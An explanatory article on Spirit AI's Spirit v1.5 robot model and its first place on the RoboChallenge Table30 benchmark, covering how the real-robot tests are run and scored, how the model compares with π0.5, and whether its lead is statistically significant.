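# Spirit v1.5: the open robot model that ranked first on RoboChallenge in January 2026

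## What did Spirit AI announce in January 2026?

Spirit v1.5 is an AI model that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a cup on a coaster, and outputs movements for a robot arm. The Chinese startup Spirit AI released it in January 2026, when it ranked first on RoboChallenge, a public benchmark that tests models from different teams on the same everyday tasks with real robots. Dexmal, a robotics company, and Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, had presented the benchmark in October 2025. Its first set of tests, Table30, has thirty tasks that a robot does on or around a table.

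*Spirit-v1.5* (2026), Spirit AI's code page for the model, lists it as first on Table30 as of 11 January. In a press release on 12 January, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), the company announced that the model had placed first overall. It also said that it was publishing the model's weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and its evaluation code so that other people could check the result. The release did not give a score or name any rival.

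Xinhua reported both on 13 January in *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). "Embodied intelligence" is the usual term in China for AI that acts through a physical body. The state news agency cited the leaderboard's total score of 66.09 and success rate of 50.33%, and presented the result as a Chinese model passing a leading American one, Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It added that no other model on the leaderboard had a success rate above 50%.

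RoboChallenge's testers set up the robots and watch the attempts, so the rank and the two figures are better evidence than a company's account of its own demonstrations. The rank may not last, since any team can submit a stronger model the following week. Spirit AI attributed the result to the model's unified design and its training on varied, unscripted recordings of people at work. The ranking is not a test of either explanation, because the models on the leaderboard differ in design, training data and fine-tuning all at once. Qiu Jiefan of Zhejiang University of Technology, the only outside expert Xinhua quoted, said the result showed strong overall capabilities but that the technology was not ready for large-scale deployment.

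### The company

Han Fengtao and Gao Yang founded Spirit AI, whose Chinese name is Qianxun Intelligence, in January 2024, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Spirit AI bags unicorn tag with $290.5m round*. Han had been chief technology officer of Rokae Robotics, which makes industrial robots, and Gao is an assistant professor at Tsinghua University. Xinhua reports that the company was founded in Hangzhou; its headquarters are now in Beijing. It released the humanoid robot Moz1 in June 2025. Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the debut a year later of Moz2, which the company intends for shops, hotels and office buildings. In KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*, Han said that about 80% of the company's effort goes into the model and 20% into hardware. The company describes its goal as a "universal brain" for robots. Six weeks after the ranking,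 Caixin's *China’s Spirit AI Valued at Over 10 Billion Yuan* (2026) reported that the startup had raised nearly 2 billion yuan, about $290 million. Spirit v1.5 earned its RoboChallenge result on arms from other manufacturers, not on the Moz robots.

### What a vision-language-action model is

Spirit v1.5 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. VLAs differ from the older way of programming a robot, which uses separate programs for perception, planning and control. If the robot has to put a cup on a coaster, for example, the perception program finds both objects in the camera image. The planning program works out where to grip the cup and what path to carry it along, and the control program turns that path into commands for the motors.

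*TiPToP* (2026) describes a recent system of this kind, in which the programs have to pass a lot of information to one another. Its perception module uses the first camera image and the instruction to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, with a shape for each object, a list of possible grips and a formal statement of the goal. The planning module searches for a sequence of steps, and for the exact grips, placements and collision-free paths that would make the sequence work. The execution module then moves the arm along the planned path without using the cameras to replan.

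A VLA does all this in one neural network. The network receives the images and the instruction, returns the next movements, then receives fresh images and repeats the process many times during a task. It learns from examples how to turn images into movements, so nobody programs the steps in between. Most VLAs have two main parts, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026): a backbone, a network that has already learned to relate images to text, and an action head, which turns the backbone's internal representation into motor commands. The backbone is useful because it brings knowledge from outside robotics. Google's RT-2, an early VLA from 2023, started from a model trained on internet images and text, and some of what that model had learned about objects and words carried over to the robot.

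Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* that engineers can inspect and adjust a chain of separate programs, but such a system usually handles only the tasks its designers foresaw, and adapting it to new ones takes a lot of work. A VLA can in principle take on any task that someone can describe and demonstrate, but its failures are harder to explain, and most VLAs still work well only under constrained conditions. Spirit AI argues that a single network loses less information than a chain of programs does. That may be right, but first place on Table30 is weak evidence for it. Every model in the benchmark's first published results was a VLA, so the table mostly ranked VLAs against one another.

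Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from a large and varied collection of data, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on data from a particular task or robot, often recordings of a person steering the arm by remote control. Han told KrASIA that pretraining is like getting the general idea of swimming from videos, and fine-tuning is like having a coach in the water correct your strokes.

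A checkpoint is a saved set of the network's weights. Each round of fine-tuning produces a new one, so a single base model can have dozens of fine-tuned checkpoints. Spirit AI's January release included the base model and one checkpoint fine-tuned for a single Table30 task, clearing clutter from a desk into a basket.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains that the organizers supply up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and expect teams to fine-tune on them. A team may train a separate checkpoint for every task and enter them all under one name. The "Spirit v1.5" entry on the leaderboard could therefore be either a single network that performs all thirty tasks or a set of specialized networks fine-tuned from the same base model.

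### Why robot models are hard to compare

A robot model's test results depend partly on where the robot is tested, whereas a language model can answer the same file of questions on any suitable computer. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the things that vary between two supposedly identical tests: object positions, camera angles, lighting and the physical properties of the objects the robot handles. Someone also has to put everything back after each attempt and repair the robot when it breaks. Researchers therefore tend to report few attempts, so luck can greatly affect their results. Yakefu and colleagues write that in their experience a measured success rate can go from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, with the same model, task and props.

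The way a model is connected to a robot can matter as much as the model itself. Hochedel and Lalonde fine-tuned OpenVLA, a freely available VLA, and an improved version of it for a UR5e arm. The results looked promising on recorded data, but the real arm behaved unstably when the models controlled it. Besides the models themselves, the behaviour depended on which coordinate frame the movements referred to, whether images and movements lined up in time, and whether the software prepared images the same way in training and use. Another team with the same model might have got these details right and published a much better result. So when two laboratories each report a success rate from their own robots, the gap may have little to do with which model is better.

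Simulators avoid some of these problems. A simulated table returns to exactly the same state after every attempt, and thousands of attempts cost little. But simulators omit or distort much of the physical world, including how surfaces look to a camera and how objects move when pushed. In an interview in AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026), Gao said that simulators handle rigid bodies well but still struggle with objects such as flexible electric cables. Table30 includes folding a dishcloth and plugging in a network cable, so a simulated version would be least trustworthy on some of the tasks that are hardest for robots. RoboChallenge instead offers every team the same fleet of real robots, which the team's model controls over the internet.

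### The model that had led the table

Spirit AI had for some time been comparing itself with Physical Intelligence, the American startup that makes π0.5 (pronounced "pi zero point five"). In October 2024, Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes, a long task with soft material that earlier systems of this type had not managed. Han called it the turning point for the field. KrASIA reports that Spirit AI responded in March 2025 with a video of an earlier model, Spirit v1, folding clothes in one continuous take. Han also says that two of Physical Intelligence's founders had the same academic adviser as Gao.

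π0.5 followed in April 2025. Its designers were not chiefly after dexterity. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company says that it wanted a robot to do familiar kinds of chores in homes that it had never seen. To get there it mixed many sources of training data: recordings from several types of robot in many places, images and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a job step by step. To find out which sources mattered, the company trained versions of the model with one source left out and had them move named objects, of kinds missing from the robot data, into a drawer. The full model succeeded 94% of the time. Without the web data the figure fell to 74%, and without the recordings of stationary robots in many different environments it fell to 31%.

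Table30 does little to test whether a model can cope with an unfamiliar home, which was the purpose of π0.5, because the benchmark provides plentiful demonstrations of the tasks it tests, recorded on the same kinds of robot. π0.5 still came first in the table that Yakefu and colleagues published in October 2025, with a success rate of 42.67%, well ahead of its predecessor π0 at 28.33%. The benchmark's organisers, not Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned π0.5 for that entry, whereas Spirit AI prepared its own model for the test. A company has more reason to keep improving its own entry than an organiser who needs a reasonable baseline, and a headline about a Chinese model overtaking an American one leaves out this difference.

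Still, π0.5 was a strong competitor. In autumn 2026, about a year and a half after it was published, Nguyen and colleagues gave five VLAs the same 100 demonstrations of each task, and π0.5 came first on two of the four types of robot in their study.

### Two numbers

The 50.33% success rate in Xinhua's report is the share of attempts in which the robot completed every critical stage of the task. Table30 allows ten attempts at each of its thirty tasks, so the figure corresponds to 151 successes out of 300. The score of 66.09 is an average out of 100 that gives credit for completed stages and deducts points for retries, so a model can earn many points without finishing a task. In the benchmark's own tests, π0.5 failed all ten attempts to sort three books onto a shelf but still scored 60.

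## How does RoboChallenge test a model on real robots?

Both figures come from tests on robots at RoboChallenge's own site, where staff grade each attempt, or rollout. Entrants run their models on their own computers and never handle the robots.

### The robots

Yakefu and colleagues began with ten robots of four types. The UR5 is a six-joint industrial arm, and the Franka Panda is a seven-joint arm that many research laboratories use. The ARX-5 is a cheaper six-joint arm mounted on a table. The Cobot Magic Aloha has two six-joint arms on a mobile base, so it does all the two-handed tasks. Earlier online testing systems had offered only a few tasks on one or two robots.

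The organisers wanted robots that could run day and night, were familiar to researchers, and were unlikely to hurt a tester or crush an object. The arms also had to accept up to 100 position commands a second and return to the same spot to within about a millimetre. The UR5 lasts for years in factories. The ARX-5 and the Aloha break down far more often but cost much less to replace. When a robot fails during a test, staff pause the evaluation until the robot is repaired.

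Most Table30 tasks use the two cheaper types of robot, the ARX-5 and the Aloha, which have eleven each. The UR5 has six and the Franka two. A different mix of robots might have produced a different leaderboard. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked the same models on several types of robot, the rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). But each type of robot in that study had its own tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

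Every robot has a camera that looks down on the work area and another on each arm near the gripper. The ARX-5 and the Franka also have a side camera, according to RoboChallenge's description of its dataset, while the UR5 has only two views. The extra views help when the arm blocks the main camera's view.

### An evaluation, step by step

A team starts by downloading the demonstrations. Each one contains video from all the robot's cameras at 30 frames a second, plus the joint angles and gripper position. One sample recording in the dataset's documentation lasts 56 seconds. At that length, a full set of 1,000 would total more than 15 hours for a single task.

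The team fine-tunes its model and writes a program to connect it to the robot. RoboChallenge supplies sample code and a simulated server that replays recorded data, so the team can find mistakes before a real arm moves. The team then submits a request naming the model and the tasks. Staff schedule each request by hand because the props and a tester have to be ready. The wait can last from hours to days. The team's program keeps checking for its turn and loads the model a few minutes before the start.

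During the test, the program repeats a cycle described in RoboChallenge's instructions for a 2026 competition. It requests the current camera images and receives them with the exact time and the robot's joint positions. The images are 224 by 224 pixels unless the team requests another size. The model computes the next movements, and the program sends them back as rows of numbers, with a duration for each row. A row for the Aloha has fourteen numbers: target angles for the six joints of each arm, and a setting for each gripper. The movements join a queue, and the robot carries them out in the order they arrived. The team cannot withdraw a movement once it is queued.

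The sample code waits for the queue to empty before it requests new images. The images then show the robot at rest, but the arm sits idle while the model computes. A team can instead request images while the arm is still moving and send new movements before the old ones run out. To avoid jerks and errors, it needs to know when the cameras took each image and how many movements are still in the queue, and the system reports both. Long batches of movements also have a drawback, because the model cannot correct a movement that is already in the queue.

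After a test, RoboChallenge publishes the results, the machine's logs and a video of every rollout on its website. A team that finds a grading error in its own videos can ask for a correction. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026), an outside project, uses the recordings to score the Table30 rollouts again with an automated evaluator. The total had reached 41,969 rollouts by May 2026, according to Chen's *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (2026).

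### Why entrants keep their models

Robot competitions have often asked entrants to hand over their model's weights or a container, a package holding the model and all the software it needs. Yakefu and colleagues rejected both. A model that works on its makers' computers often fails on someone else's because the graphics cards, drivers and software versions differ, and the makers can hardly find the fault without full access to the organisers' machine. Containers are meant to solve this problem, but Yakefu and colleagues found that they didn't in competitions the team had entered.

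In RoboChallenge, the entrant's program contacts the robot whenever it needs to. RoboArena, a testing network of seven academic institutions, instead sends images to a server run by the entrant and receives movements in return. That server needs an address that outsiders can reach, which many entrants' networks do not provide. RoboChallenge's organisers also thought that existing systems tied entrants to a fixed rhythm in which the robot stops, waits for an answer and moves again.

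Under this arrangement, the organisers cannot see which model is running. The entrant is also responsible for all the connecting code, which was part of Hochedel and Lalonde's trouble with OpenVLA. An experienced company therefore has an advantage over a group of students using the same weights.

### How testers can change the result

A human tester still has to choose the props and put them back in place before each rollout. To find out how much this matters, Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester run the same two tasks, with one model for each task. Experienced testers had recorded the demonstrations and were told to place the objects the way they had while recording. Uninformed testers read the written instructions and started immediately. "Adaptive" testers had built the models and tried to get the highest success rate they could.

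Success rates for the same models varied by tester. Adaptive testers got better results, while uninformed testers got less stable ones. Experienced testers came closer to a fair test, but it is hard to reproduce a whole range of positions from memory.

A plot of one adaptive tester's work shows how the success rate rose. The model succeeded more often when a box lay in certain places and at certain angles. The tester noticed which rollouts had worked and moved the box towards those "sweet spots", though the placements still looked random. Uninformed testers could hit or miss the same spots by accident, because nobody had told them how far to move the box.

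The experiment is a good reason to discount success rates that developers measure on their own robots, because a developer who wants a model to do well could gradually come to choose the same placements as the adaptive testers without meaning to cheat. However, those testers were trying to raise the score, and two tasks are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

Starting positions can also mislead careful researchers. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two models that folded T-shirts from five starting arrangements. The models succeeded in 72% and 80% of rollouts. Both always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one model had happened to start more often from the easy arrangements, it would have looked far better than the other.

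### Matching the starting scene

RoboChallenge leaves the tester little to decide when setting up a scene. The organisers keep some demonstrations out of the training data. Before each rollout, the tester's screen shows the first image from one of these recordings laid over the live camera view. The tester moves the objects until the two images match, and also checks details such as the table's position. Every model then faces nearly the same starting scenes, and the tester doesn't need to know how the demonstrations were recorded. Yakefu and colleagues report that results were even more stable this way than with experienced testers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had recommended such overlays a year earlier.

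The overlay does not control the light in the room, and the cameras shift slightly over the months. RoboChallenge leaves these changes in on purpose, as disturbances that a good model should tolerate. It argues that VLAs, with their billions of parameters, are hard to disturb in this way. As a check, its team altered or partly covered the images from one moment in a typical run, and the models' planned movements stayed much the same.

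That check covers a single moment and does not measure success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report contrary evidence. One of their shirt-folding models succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts from four starting arrangements, but failed all eight rollouts from the same arrangements after someone reorganised the laboratory. They suspected that some change in the surroundings had affected the model. Large VLAs may well be more robust, but only repeated tests of the same model, weeks apart, would show by how much.

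Because the starting scenes are fixed, a team could adjust its model to handle those scenes well without making it better at the task in general. The scenes are absent from the training data, but anyone can see them in the published videos. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say they have not observed it in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model tuned to the test scenes would look like a good model until someone moved the objects.

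A later competition on the same platform, at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, made such tuning harder. Under the rules in GigaAI's *RoboChallenge Track Guide*, each team may submit 100 task evaluations across twenty basic tasks. It gets only one attempt at each of ten bonus tasks, so it cannot use an earlier result on those tasks to adjust its model.

### Stable results and fair rankings

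Yakefu and colleagues distinguish between stability and fairness in a benchmark. A result is stable if the same model gets about the same success rate when tested again. A ranking is fair if the better model reliably comes out ahead, even when both models' success rates rise or fall together. Perfect stability would guarantee fairness, but real robots cannot provide it because rollouts done on the same day share the same light and the same state of the machine.

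Table30 uses a procedure called the benchmark protocol, which is designed to give stable results. Staff test each model when its turn comes, so the leaderboard compares results from different days. They may have tested π0.5 and Spirit v1.5 weeks or months apart, possibly on different arms of the same type. The order of the two models is therefore reliable only to the extent that testing conditions stayed constant.

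The RoboChallenge paper also proposes a comparative protocol, intended to be fair, for future competitions. It was not used for the leaderboard. The tester first sets out the objects. The system then picks one of the competing models at random, and the tester watches the rollout without knowing which model is in control. This keeps the tester from preparing an easier scene for a favourite or grading it more kindly.

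The RoboChallenge paper claims that, under its blind protocol, a tester cannot change the ranking of two models if one is better than the other. That holds if the better model does better from every starting position. But two models may do best from different starting positions, and then a tester's habits in placing objects could accidentally favour one of them. To prevent this, the protocol would also need varied starting scenes.

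Other groups have since run large blind comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues describe how RoboArena's evaluators chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous models back to back in the same scene. The ranking from 612 such comparisons was closer to the ranking from an exhaustive test than rankings from conventional single-site tests were. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 similar comparisons at 124 sites. They needed roughly 1,000 comparisons to approach the final ranking when they drew pairs of models evenly, and 400 to 500 when software chose the most informative pairs. A leaderboard that accepts new entries every week would have to keep older models available for such comparisons, which is harder when each model runs on its owner's computers.

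### The thirty tasks

The organisers chose tasks that look trivial to a person, from homes, restaurants, workplaces and children's play. Some examples are:

- stacking three bowls
- pressing a pink, a blue and a green button in that order
- scanning the QR code on a medicine box
- watering a potted plant with a kettle
- tearing off a piece of clear tape and sticking it to a box
- making a vegetable sandwich

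The tasks deliberately vary in difficulty so that weak models can score something and strong ones still have room to improve. In Chen's summary of the leaderboard on 23 January 2026, the top three models all stacked the bowls without a failure, but making sandwiches and arranging paper cups remained hard.

Yakefu and colleagues call Table30 a "necessity test", meaning that a general-purpose robot should pass it, but a more specialized robot may pass too. The tasks use props already shown in the demonstrations and require little understanding of language. For example, the instruction for the flower task is "insert the three flowers on the table into the vase one by one", but a model fine-tuned only for that task could succeed without using the instruction.

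### One model per task, or one for many

Teams can enter Table30 in two settings. The task-specific setting allows a separate checkpoint for each task, trained on all of that task's demonstrations. The authors' training took about a day per task on a machine with eight graphics processors, or roughly a month of machine time for the whole benchmark. In the generalist setting, one model learns many tasks together and must use the instruction to identify the task. For their generalist tests, the authors used about 50 demonstrations of each task and trained a separate model for each type of robot.

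π0.5 did much worse as a generalist, with a success rate of about 18% against 43% in the task-specific setting. The drop does not show that learning several tasks together does harm. The generalist version also had far fewer demonstrations of each task, and college volunteers, not the organisers, fine-tuned it. On a few tasks, including opening the drawer and clearing the dining table, the generalist did better.

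The CVPR contest was stricter about this than Table30. To receive a score, a team had to use one model for all of a robot's basic tasks, or for all of its bonus tasks. Staff ran the tasks in an unannounced order, so a team could not load a specialised model for each one.

### Where the first models failed

The organisers labelled each task with the difficulties it involves, so a task can have several labels. They then averaged the success rates of the first five entries: π0 and π0.5 in both settings, and Microsoft's CogACT in the task-specific one.

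| Label | What the task involves | Tasks | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same picture can appear at different stages | 3 | 5% |
| Soft body | Objects that bend or fold | 3 | 8% |
| Precise 3D | Gripping or placing at an exact point | 12 | 18% |
| Bimanual | Both arms at once | 8 | 20% |
| Multiview | More than one camera | 5 | 21% |
| Repeated | The same skill at least three times | 10 | 22% |
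| Classification | Different objects go to different places | 5 | 27% |
| Manipulation | Hinges or racks | 6 | 28% |
| Simple pick | Picking up an object and putting it down | 4 | 42% |
| All tasks | | 30 | 22% |

Yakefu and colleagues attribute the very low figure for temporal tasks to a lack of memory. All the models they tested used only images from a single moment. If a robot has to go somewhere and come back, its view halfway out may look the same as its view halfway back, so such a model can't tell which way the robot was going.

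Soft objects are also difficult, because a cloth changes shape unpredictably when a gripper pulls it and the robot usually has to grip it at a very exact point. The authors attribute the trouble with precise tasks to the models' low image resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. Sorting objects into the right places went a little better than average, which is consistent with a backbone having learned about objects in its earlier training.

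The RoboChallenge team had expected tasks that need two arms, several cameras or many repetitions to be unusually hard, but success rates on these were close to the average. They attribute this to almost every task in the set being difficult in some way, which makes the average task hard already.

These explanations are plausible, but the averages are not enough to confirm them. The temporal and soft-body labels cover only three tasks each, and those tasks may be hard for other reasons. A direct test would give the same model a memory or sharper images and change nothing else. Chen's figures from 2026 suggest that results in the two hardest categories have since diverged. The best success rate on temporal tasks had reached 40%, by the model wall-oss-v0.1, while the best on soft objects was still only 13.3%.

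## What does a score of 66.09 mean, and how large was the lead?

A tester can award each rollout up to ten points. RoboChallenge divides every task into stages with fixed values, and the robot earns a stage's points by completing it. Yakefu and colleagues give the stages for opening a drawer as an example:

| Stage | Points | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | yes |
| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | yes |
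| The drawer comes open | 4 | yes |
| The arm returns to its starting position | 1 | no |

Only the critical stages count towards success, so a robot that opens the drawer and then stops still succeeds but scores nine points instead of ten.

The tester takes off half a point for each retry, for example when the gripper closes beside the handle and has to go back. Suppose a robot misses the handle twice, then pulls the drawer open and leaves its arm there. It earns 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points and loses one for the two retries, so the rollout succeeds with a score of 8. A robot that reaches the drawer and turns its gripper correctly but cannot pull the drawer open gets 5 points and fails.

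Testers end a rollout early if the deductions push a stage's points below zero or if the robot fails more than four retries in a row. The rule is meant to save testing time, but it also limits how far a model can get by retrying repeatedly.

Each task is worth up to 100 points over ten rollouts, and the leaderboard score is the average over the thirty tasks. Spirit v1.5's score of 66.09 means it earned about 1,983 of the 3,000 available points, not that it completed two thirds of the tasks. Every task has the same weight, so turning on a faucet counts as much as making a sandwich. One more successful rollout adds a third of a percentage point to the success rate. Retries matter much less, since sixty of them, spread over the 300 rollouts, lower the overall score by only one point.

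### Points without success

A model can score higher on a task it never completes than on one it sometimes completes. π0.5 scored 60 for sorting books, where it never succeeded, and 55 for scanning the QR code on a medicine box, where it succeeded in half of its rollouts.

A score can also fall below the success rate. π0.5 put the can opener in the drawer in eight of ten rollouts. Eight clean successes would have earned 80 points, but it scored 77.5 across all ten rollouts, so it must have lost points for retries or skipped non-critical stages.

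A rough calculation separates the points for finished and unfinished tasks. If all of Spirit v1.5's 151 successes had earned the full 10 points, they would account for 1,510 of its 1,983 points, leaving 473 for its 149 failures, or 3.2 points each. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 3.3 points per failure. Both averages are slightly too low because some successes will have lost points, but they suggest that Spirit v1.5 led because it finished more often, and that its failed attempts got no further than π0.5's.

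### The leaderboard in January

Spirit v1.5 scored 66.09 to π0.5's 61.84, a lead of 4.25 points. It succeeded in 151 rollouts (50.33%) to π0.5's 128 (42.67%), a lead of 7.67 percentage points. The lead is smaller on score because the score also includes credit for unfinished attempts, where Spirit v1.5 had no advantage.

The third-placed model, wall-oss-v0.1, was further behind. In a short news item on the release, Ullah reports a success rate of 35.33%, or 106 successful rollouts, which is 45 fewer than Spirit v1.5.

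Yakefu and colleagues published two different results for π0.5. Their ranking gives 42.67%, or 128 successes, but the task-by-task table in the same paper averages 43.7%, or 131 successes. *DM0* (2026), a paper on a later robot model, has a breakdown of the leaderboard from before 10 February that also adds up to 128. It differs from the earlier table on two tasks: π0.5's successes fall from eight to four for putting fruit in a basket and rise from four to five for sorting electronic products. The organisers may have repeated those tests or corrected the grades. Spirit v1.5's total also changed, from 151 successes in January to 153 in the later breakdown.

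### Where Spirit v1.5 gained and lost

The February breakdown shows which tasks the lead came from. Spirit v1.5 did better than π0.5 on thirteen tasks and worse on five, and the two were level on twelve. These are the eighteen tasks on which they differed:

| Task | Robot | Spirit v1.5 (of 10) | π0.5 (of 10) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press three buttons in order | Franka | 9 | 0 | +9 |
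| Put fruit in a basket | UR5 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Turn on a light switch | ARX-5 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Sweep up rubbish | Aloha | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Hang up a toothbrush cup | UR5 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Move objects into a box | Franka | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Open a drawer | ARX-5 | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Shred scrap paper | UR5 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Clear a dining table | Aloha | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Pour fries onto a plate | Aloha | 5 | 3 | +2 |
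| Find the green boxes | ARX-5 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Put a pen in a pencil case | Aloha | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Stick tape to a box | Aloha | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Stack two coloured blocks | UR5 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Sort electronic products | ARX-5 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Plug in a network cable | Aloha | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Turn on a faucet | Aloha | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| Scan a QR code | Aloha | 0 | 5 | −5 |

With only ten rollouts per model, a difference of two or three successes on one task could easily be luck, and even four is weak evidence. The difference of nine on the button task is stronger evidence, and it accounts for more than a third of the 25 extra successes in this breakdown.

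The lead was also uneven across the robots. On the Franka, which has just two tasks, Spirit v1.5 was twelve successes ahead. It was seven ahead on the UR5 and six ahead on the ARX-5. On the two-armed Aloha, which has eleven tasks, both models succeeded in 50 of 110 attempts, so the result is not evidence that Spirit v1.5 was better at two-handed work.

Spirit v1.5's overall success rate was about 50%, but its results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in at least eight of ten rollouts on thirteen tasks and never succeeded on seven. π0.5 also had seven tasks with no success, and five of them were the same: sorting books, arranging paper cups, watering a plant, wiping a table and making a sandwich.

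The QR code result is odd. π0.5 succeeded five times and its predecessor π0 three times. Among the newer models, GigaBrain-0.1 succeeded once, and Spirit v1.5 and the model in *DM0* never did. The π models may have had a real advantage, perhaps because of how the organisers fine-tuned them. But they were also the earliest of these entries, so a small change in the scanner, the box or the light since October could have produced the same pattern.

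### Who prepared the π0.5 entry

The π0.5 in Xinhua's comparison was a baseline that the organisers had fine-tuned, not an entry from Physical Intelligence. A team that prepares its own entry can put a lot of work into individual tasks. *DM0* reports fine-tuning its model for 40,000 to 150,000 steps, depending on the task's complexity. For two tasks, pressing the buttons and watering the plant, the model was also trained to keep track of its progress. It succeeded in nine of ten rollouts of the first task and eight of ten of the second, whereas π0.5 had failed every rollout of both.

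π0.5's own results suggest that a better entry was possible. On the button task it got a score of 0, so it did not keep a single point in ten rollouts. The older π0 scored 39 there and Microsoft's CogACT 18, although neither finished the task. It would be strange for the strongest model in the group to be unable even to start, and a fault in that checkpoint or in the code that connected it to the robot seems more likely to me than a general weakness. Shredding paper shows something similar on a smaller scale: π0 succeeded three times and the generalist version of π0.5 twice, but the version fine-tuned only for shredding never did.

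The organisers had an advantage because they knew the robots and the data better than any entrant. Even so, first place shows only that Spirit AI's entry beat this version of π0.5. It does not show that Spirit v1.5 is the better base model, or that it would have beaten an entry from Physical Intelligence. If a repaired checkpoint had pressed the buttons as reliably as Spirit v1.5 did, the January gap would have shrunk from 23 rollouts to 14.

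### Could 23 rollouts be luck?

Two equally good models would rarely get exactly the same number of successes in 300 rollouts. The usual way to judge a gap is to divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone produces. The result, called z, would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only one time in twenty if the models were equally good.

The simplest version, a pooled two-proportion test, combines the two models' 600 rollouts, of which 279 (46.5%) succeeded. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.465 × 0.535 × (1/300 + 1/300), which is 4.1 percentage points. Dividing the 7.67-point gap by 4.1 gives a z of about 1.9. Equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time, so the lead narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

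This test treats every rollout as equally likely to succeed, which is far from true on Table30. Each model stacked the bowls in all ten attempts and failed to wipe the table in all ten, and luck probably had little to do with either result. Both models also faced the same thirty tasks, so neither had an easier set.

A second test keeps the tasks fixed and counts only chance variation within each task. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of one rollout is p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task it completes half the time, 0.09 for one it completes 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never completes. Averaged over the thirty tasks in the February breakdown, the variance is 0.122 for π0.5 and 0.121 for Spirit v1.5. The pooled test uses 0.249, about twice as much, because it also treats differences in difficulty between tasks as chance variation.

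The standard error is now the square root of (0.122 + 0.121)/270, or 3.0 points. Dividing by 270 instead of 300 corrects for estimating each task's success rate from only ten rollouts; without the correction, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The January gap is then about 2.6 standard errors, and equally good models would show a gap that large about 1% of the time. The 95% range for the true lead is about 2 to 13 percentage points.

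The small disagreements over the totals matter more than they might seem to:

| Successes compared | Gap in rollouts | z, pooled | z, fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 and 131 (π0.5 from the paper's task table) | 20 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 151 and 128 (January leaderboard) | 23 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 153 and 128 (February breakdown) | 25 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The fixed-task test is suited to judging which entry was better on Table30, and Spirit v1.5 comes out ahead on it with all three sets of totals. Its lead over wall-oss-v0.1 is clear even with the pooled test (z = 3.7).

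Neither test accounts for differences in conditions between testing days. Both assume that rollouts are independent, but a shifted camera or a worn gripper could affect all ten rollouts of a task in the same direction. Matching the starting scenes removes only some of this variation. The organisers could measure the rest by rerunning both models alternately on the same days.

The tests also don't show whether Spirit v1.5 would lead on thirty different tasks. The February breakdown allows a rough estimate if Table30 is treated as a random sample of tabletop tasks. Spirit v1.5's lead averages 8.3 points per task, but it varies so much between tasks that the standard error is 4.7 points and the 95% range runs from about −1 to 18 points. Spirit v1.5 might well have led on another set of tasks too, but this result cannot rule out a tie.

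Without the button task, the February gap falls from 25 rollouts to 16, and z in the fixed-task test falls from 2.8 to 1.8. But dropping the leader's best task after seeing the results biases the comparison against it, and dropping the QR code task instead would widen the gap to 30 rollouts.

### Scoring the videos again

RoboChallenge's stage points are coarse, and a person has to award them. PRM-as-a-Judge, the outside project that scores the public Table30 videos again, uses a process reward model instead. This is a neural network that looks at images from a rollout and estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 when it is complete. The estimates form a curve over the length of the video. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, derive five measures from it:

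- **Milestone coverage:** whether the rollout reached a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the task.
- **Maximum progress:** the highest point on the curve.
- **Path-weighted progress length:** how directly the robot made progress, with a lower value for moving back and forth or for ending short of the goal.
- **Cumulative regret area:** how far, on average, the robot was below the best point it had reached so far.
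- **Stagnation ratio:** the share of time steps in which almost nothing changed.

If a robot gets to 0.8, slips back to 0.5 and then finishes at 1, the curve moves a total of 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.6 for a net gain of 1, so the path measure is 1/1.6, or about 0.63. A direct run would get 1. Under RoboChallenge's rules, the same slip might count as a single retry and lose the robot half a point, however long the recovery took.

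The measures are most useful for telling failures apart. In a simulated task where a robot puts coloured blocks in order, Ji and colleagues found that π0 completed 8% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT, the improved version of OpenVLA, completed none. But π0 reached the three-quarter mark in 40% of rollouts, while OpenVLA-OFT reached it in only 6%.

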